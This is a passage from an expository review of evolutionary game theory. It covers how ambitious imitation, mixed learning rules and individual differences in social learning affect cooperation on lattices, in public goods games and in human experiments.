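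| The exposed cooperator returns to defection | 67% | 58% | 24% |

Ambition therefore makes clusters grow faster and lose fewer of their new members.

Clusters have to form first, however. In the simulations, defectors initially did well by exploiting scattered cooperators, and only 20 to 30 per cent of the cooperators survived this phase. The defectors then had few cooperators left to exploit, so their payoffs fell, while the surviving clusters began to expand. Inside a cluster, the neighbour with the highest payoff is nearly always another cooperator, so defection rarely spreads there.

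This explains why ambition helps, but not why a population of only ambitious players does slightly worse than a mixed one. One possible reason is that ambitious players are quicker to find and copy successful defectors before clusters form. Players who choose at random would slow this down. But Perc and Wang observed that cooperation often recovered more strongly after a deeper initial fall, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

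When very few players had a weak preference, cooperators tolerated the highest cost ratio at an intermediate noise level, K ≈ 0.38, as expected on a square lattice. At u = 1, by contrast, they tolerated the lowest cost ratio at an intermediate noise level. The tolerated ratio rose as noise increased further, then levelled off above K = 4. At very high noise, players copy the chosen neighbour about half the time regardless of its payoff, so payoffs matter mainly through the choice of neighbour.

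*Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (Wang, 2026) analyses a related model mathematically and suggests why cooperators benefit from this. It distinguishes competition between direct neighbours from competition between players two steps apart. A cooperator tends to lose to a direct neighbour because it has just given up some of its own payoff to help that neighbour. When two neighbours of a third player compete to be copied by that player, the cooperator has helped the third player and not its rival. Ambition shifts competition towards this second kind, which cooperators can win.

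### When players also copy ambition

In a second version of the model, Perc and Wang gave each player its own preference wₓ, drawn from a normal distribution. In the run they describe in detail, the mean was 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.167. A player who copied a neighbour's strategy now also copied the neighbour's preference.

The distribution of preferences soon narrowed until virtually all players had the same one, and they then cooperated as much as a uniform population with that preference did in the first version. Selection can therefore produce ambitious players, but in this model it doesn't maintain a mixture of ambitious and indifferent ones. As Perc and Wang acknowledge, this version does not reproduce the result that heterogeneity helps cooperation.

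Contributions on a lattice also became almost uniform when players copied the amount along with the strategy. A half-ambitious population has an advantage only if something outside the model keeps players different.

### Why aspirations cancel out in one model and not in the other

Under self-evaluation and weak selection, personal aspiration levels cancel out because they affect switching in both directions equally. When players copy their neighbours, higher aspirations instead make a player more likely to adopt whichever strategy is doing best nearby, which is usually cooperation near a cluster of cooperators.

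This is possible only because imitators can see their neighbours' payoffs. A self-evaluating defector may be next to a successful cluster of cooperators, but their success gives it no reason to cooperate.

Selection strength also matters. Perc and Wang's main simulations use K = 0.1, which corresponds to a selection intensity β of 10, far from weak. If both u and β were instead close to zero, each player's ambition would shift the share of cooperators by a small amount proportional to that player's w, and these shifts would add up. All positions on a square lattice are equivalent, so everyone's ambition would have the same weight and only the average would matter. A population in which half the players have a preference of u would cooperate as much as one in which everyone has a preference of u/2.

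Under weak selection, cooperation on a lattice can therefore still depend on how ambitious players are, but not on how much their ambition varies. If ambition promotes cooperation, cooperation rises steadily with the share of ambitious players instead of peaking at one half. The peak that Perc and Wang found depends on strong selection.

Wang found a similar result for the weight that imitators give to their own payoff and strategy when deciding whether to copy a neighbour. In a donation game under weak selection, differences in this weight had no effect on regular networks. On scale-free networks, cooperation was generally easier to establish if well-connected players gave more weight to their own experience and also consulted more neighbours, though this pattern reversed slightly when the average weight was low. Differences between imitators can therefore matter even under weak selection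 if the players' positions are unequal, whereas personal aspiration levels cancel out on any network in two-player games.

### Populations with several learning rules

A population may also contain both imitators and players who change strategy without copying anyone. Amaral and Javarone (2017), in *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games*, found that this mixture can harm cooperation near the thresholds where cooperators barely survive. Cooperation among imitators there depends on clusters of cooperators. The other players break up these clusters because they can switch to defection even when all their neighbours cooperate, which imitators cannot do.

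A well-mixed group has no clusters to break up, and the effect depends on the multiplication factor r. *The Cooperation Ceiling* includes calculations for a public goods game with eight players, some of whom copy successful players while others learn by introspection. When r is above the group size, enough introspective players can raise the share of cooperators above one half, the ceiling for imitators alone. More introspective players are needed if the imitators respond more strongly to payoffs. When r is below the group size, adding introspective players reduces cooperation.

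Imitators can also differ in what kind of success they look for. *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies a public goods game in which players belong to several groups and copy another player's behaviour and learning rule. Under one rule, a player favours its most successful group and then copies a random member. Under another, it picks a group at random and favours the most successful member. Under a third, it favours success when choosing both the group and the member.

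The difference was large. In five networks of political collaboration, the average critical r for cooperators to outnumber defectors, as a multiple of average group size, was:

- 0.10 if players favoured successful groups
- 0.85 if they favoured both successful groups and successful members
- 1.21 if they favoured only successful members.

The payoffs suggest a reason. Within a single game the defectors always earn the most, but the successful groups are those with many cooperators.

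Perc and Wang's result has only limited relevance to public goods games. In their model, neighbours earn their payoffs in partly different surroundings, and a player often earns more than its neighbours because it lives among cooperators. In a single group sharing one pool, the highest earner is a defector, so ambition would favour defection.

When all three rules competed, cooperators were more likely to use the group rule than either of the others. In a network of co-authors in history, cooperators with the group rule made up 15.1 per cent of the population, compared with 12.8 and 12.7 per cent for those with the other two. Cooperators were a minority overall. Players copy the rules here, but random changes of strategy keep all three in the population. Perc and Wang's second version had no mechanism for this.

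### People who look at others' payoffs

Experiments suggest that people use more than one learning rule. Imitation can account for about 62 per cent of strategic choices in one set of experiments (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*). Aguilar-Janita and colleagues point to experiments in which expectations seemed to drive changes of strategy more than imitation did.

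Averages like these can hide consistent differences between people. In *Consistent individual differences in human social learning strategies*, Molleman, van den Berg and Weissing (2014) tested 128 participants in Groningen, in groups of eight. The participants played four games of 20 rounds each, including a social dilemma. Before each decision, they could pay a small fee for up to six pieces of information about other group members' previous choices and payoffs.

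In the social dilemma, participants bought information before 25 per cent of their decisions on average, and 40 per cent of their requests included payoffs. But most people either included payoffs in the majority of their requests or hardly ever did, and many kept the same habit in all four games. A follow-up experiment with 200 people confirmed the pattern.

Molleman and colleagues then simulated groups of eight to see whether such differences matter. In one version, every player was equally likely to copy successful members or the majority each time. In the other, four players always copied successful members and four always copied the majority. The average tendency was the same in both, but cooperation was less stable when the players differed. After a single player defected, those who copied success soon defected too, and once cooperators had lost their majority, so did the rest.

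This comparison is cleaner than Perc and Wang's because it changes the variety of aspirations without changing the average. Its result points in the opposite direction, probably because all eight players interact with one another, which leaves cooperators no cluster in which to earn more than a defector.

In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior* (van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing, 2015), the same researchers tested whether these habits affect how much real groups cooperate. They first observed 200 people in groups of five. Of the 145 who requested information in all three social games, 69 consistently focused on others' choices and 23 on others' success. About a month later, the researchers regrouped 160 participants by learning style, forming 16 groups that focused on choices, 8 that focused on success and 8 mixed groups.

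Groups that focused on choices cooperated significantly more in the social dilemma than groups that focused on success, and also earned more. The two types of people cooperated at almost the same rate in the first round (36 and 35 per cent), so the difference seems to come from what they learned during the game.

People who saw others' payoffs were more likely to switch when the opposite choice had earned more, which usually meant switching to defection. Among those who saw only others' choices, cooperators were more likely to continue if many others had cooperated, while defectors switched to cooperation about 35 per cent of the time whatever the others had done. This pattern resembles the moody conditional cooperation in the large network experiment. When van den Berg and colleagues simulated simplified versions of these responses, the two kinds of group again reached different levels of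 cooperation.

The mixed groups fell between the other two, but they are weak evidence about the effect of variety. Most of their members had no consistent learning style, so the groups were not a balanced combination of the two types. The experiment also had no network on which cooperators could form clusters, so it did not test the mechanism that makes ambition helpful in Perc and Wang's model.

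It is still unclear whether models should treat such habits as fixed or copied traits. The participants' preferences for one kind of information were fairly stable over the month between the two parts of the experiment. In an evolutionary model, van den Berg, Vu and Molleman (2024) found that lasting differences in social learning can emerge when its benefits are unpredictable, because selection then favours individuals who adjust their reliance on it as they develop. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* proposes that people use ordinary learning from rewards to acquire strategies such as copying the successful. If so, a person's ambition could change with how well copying successful people had worked before, and would be neither fixed for life nor copied from a neighbour.
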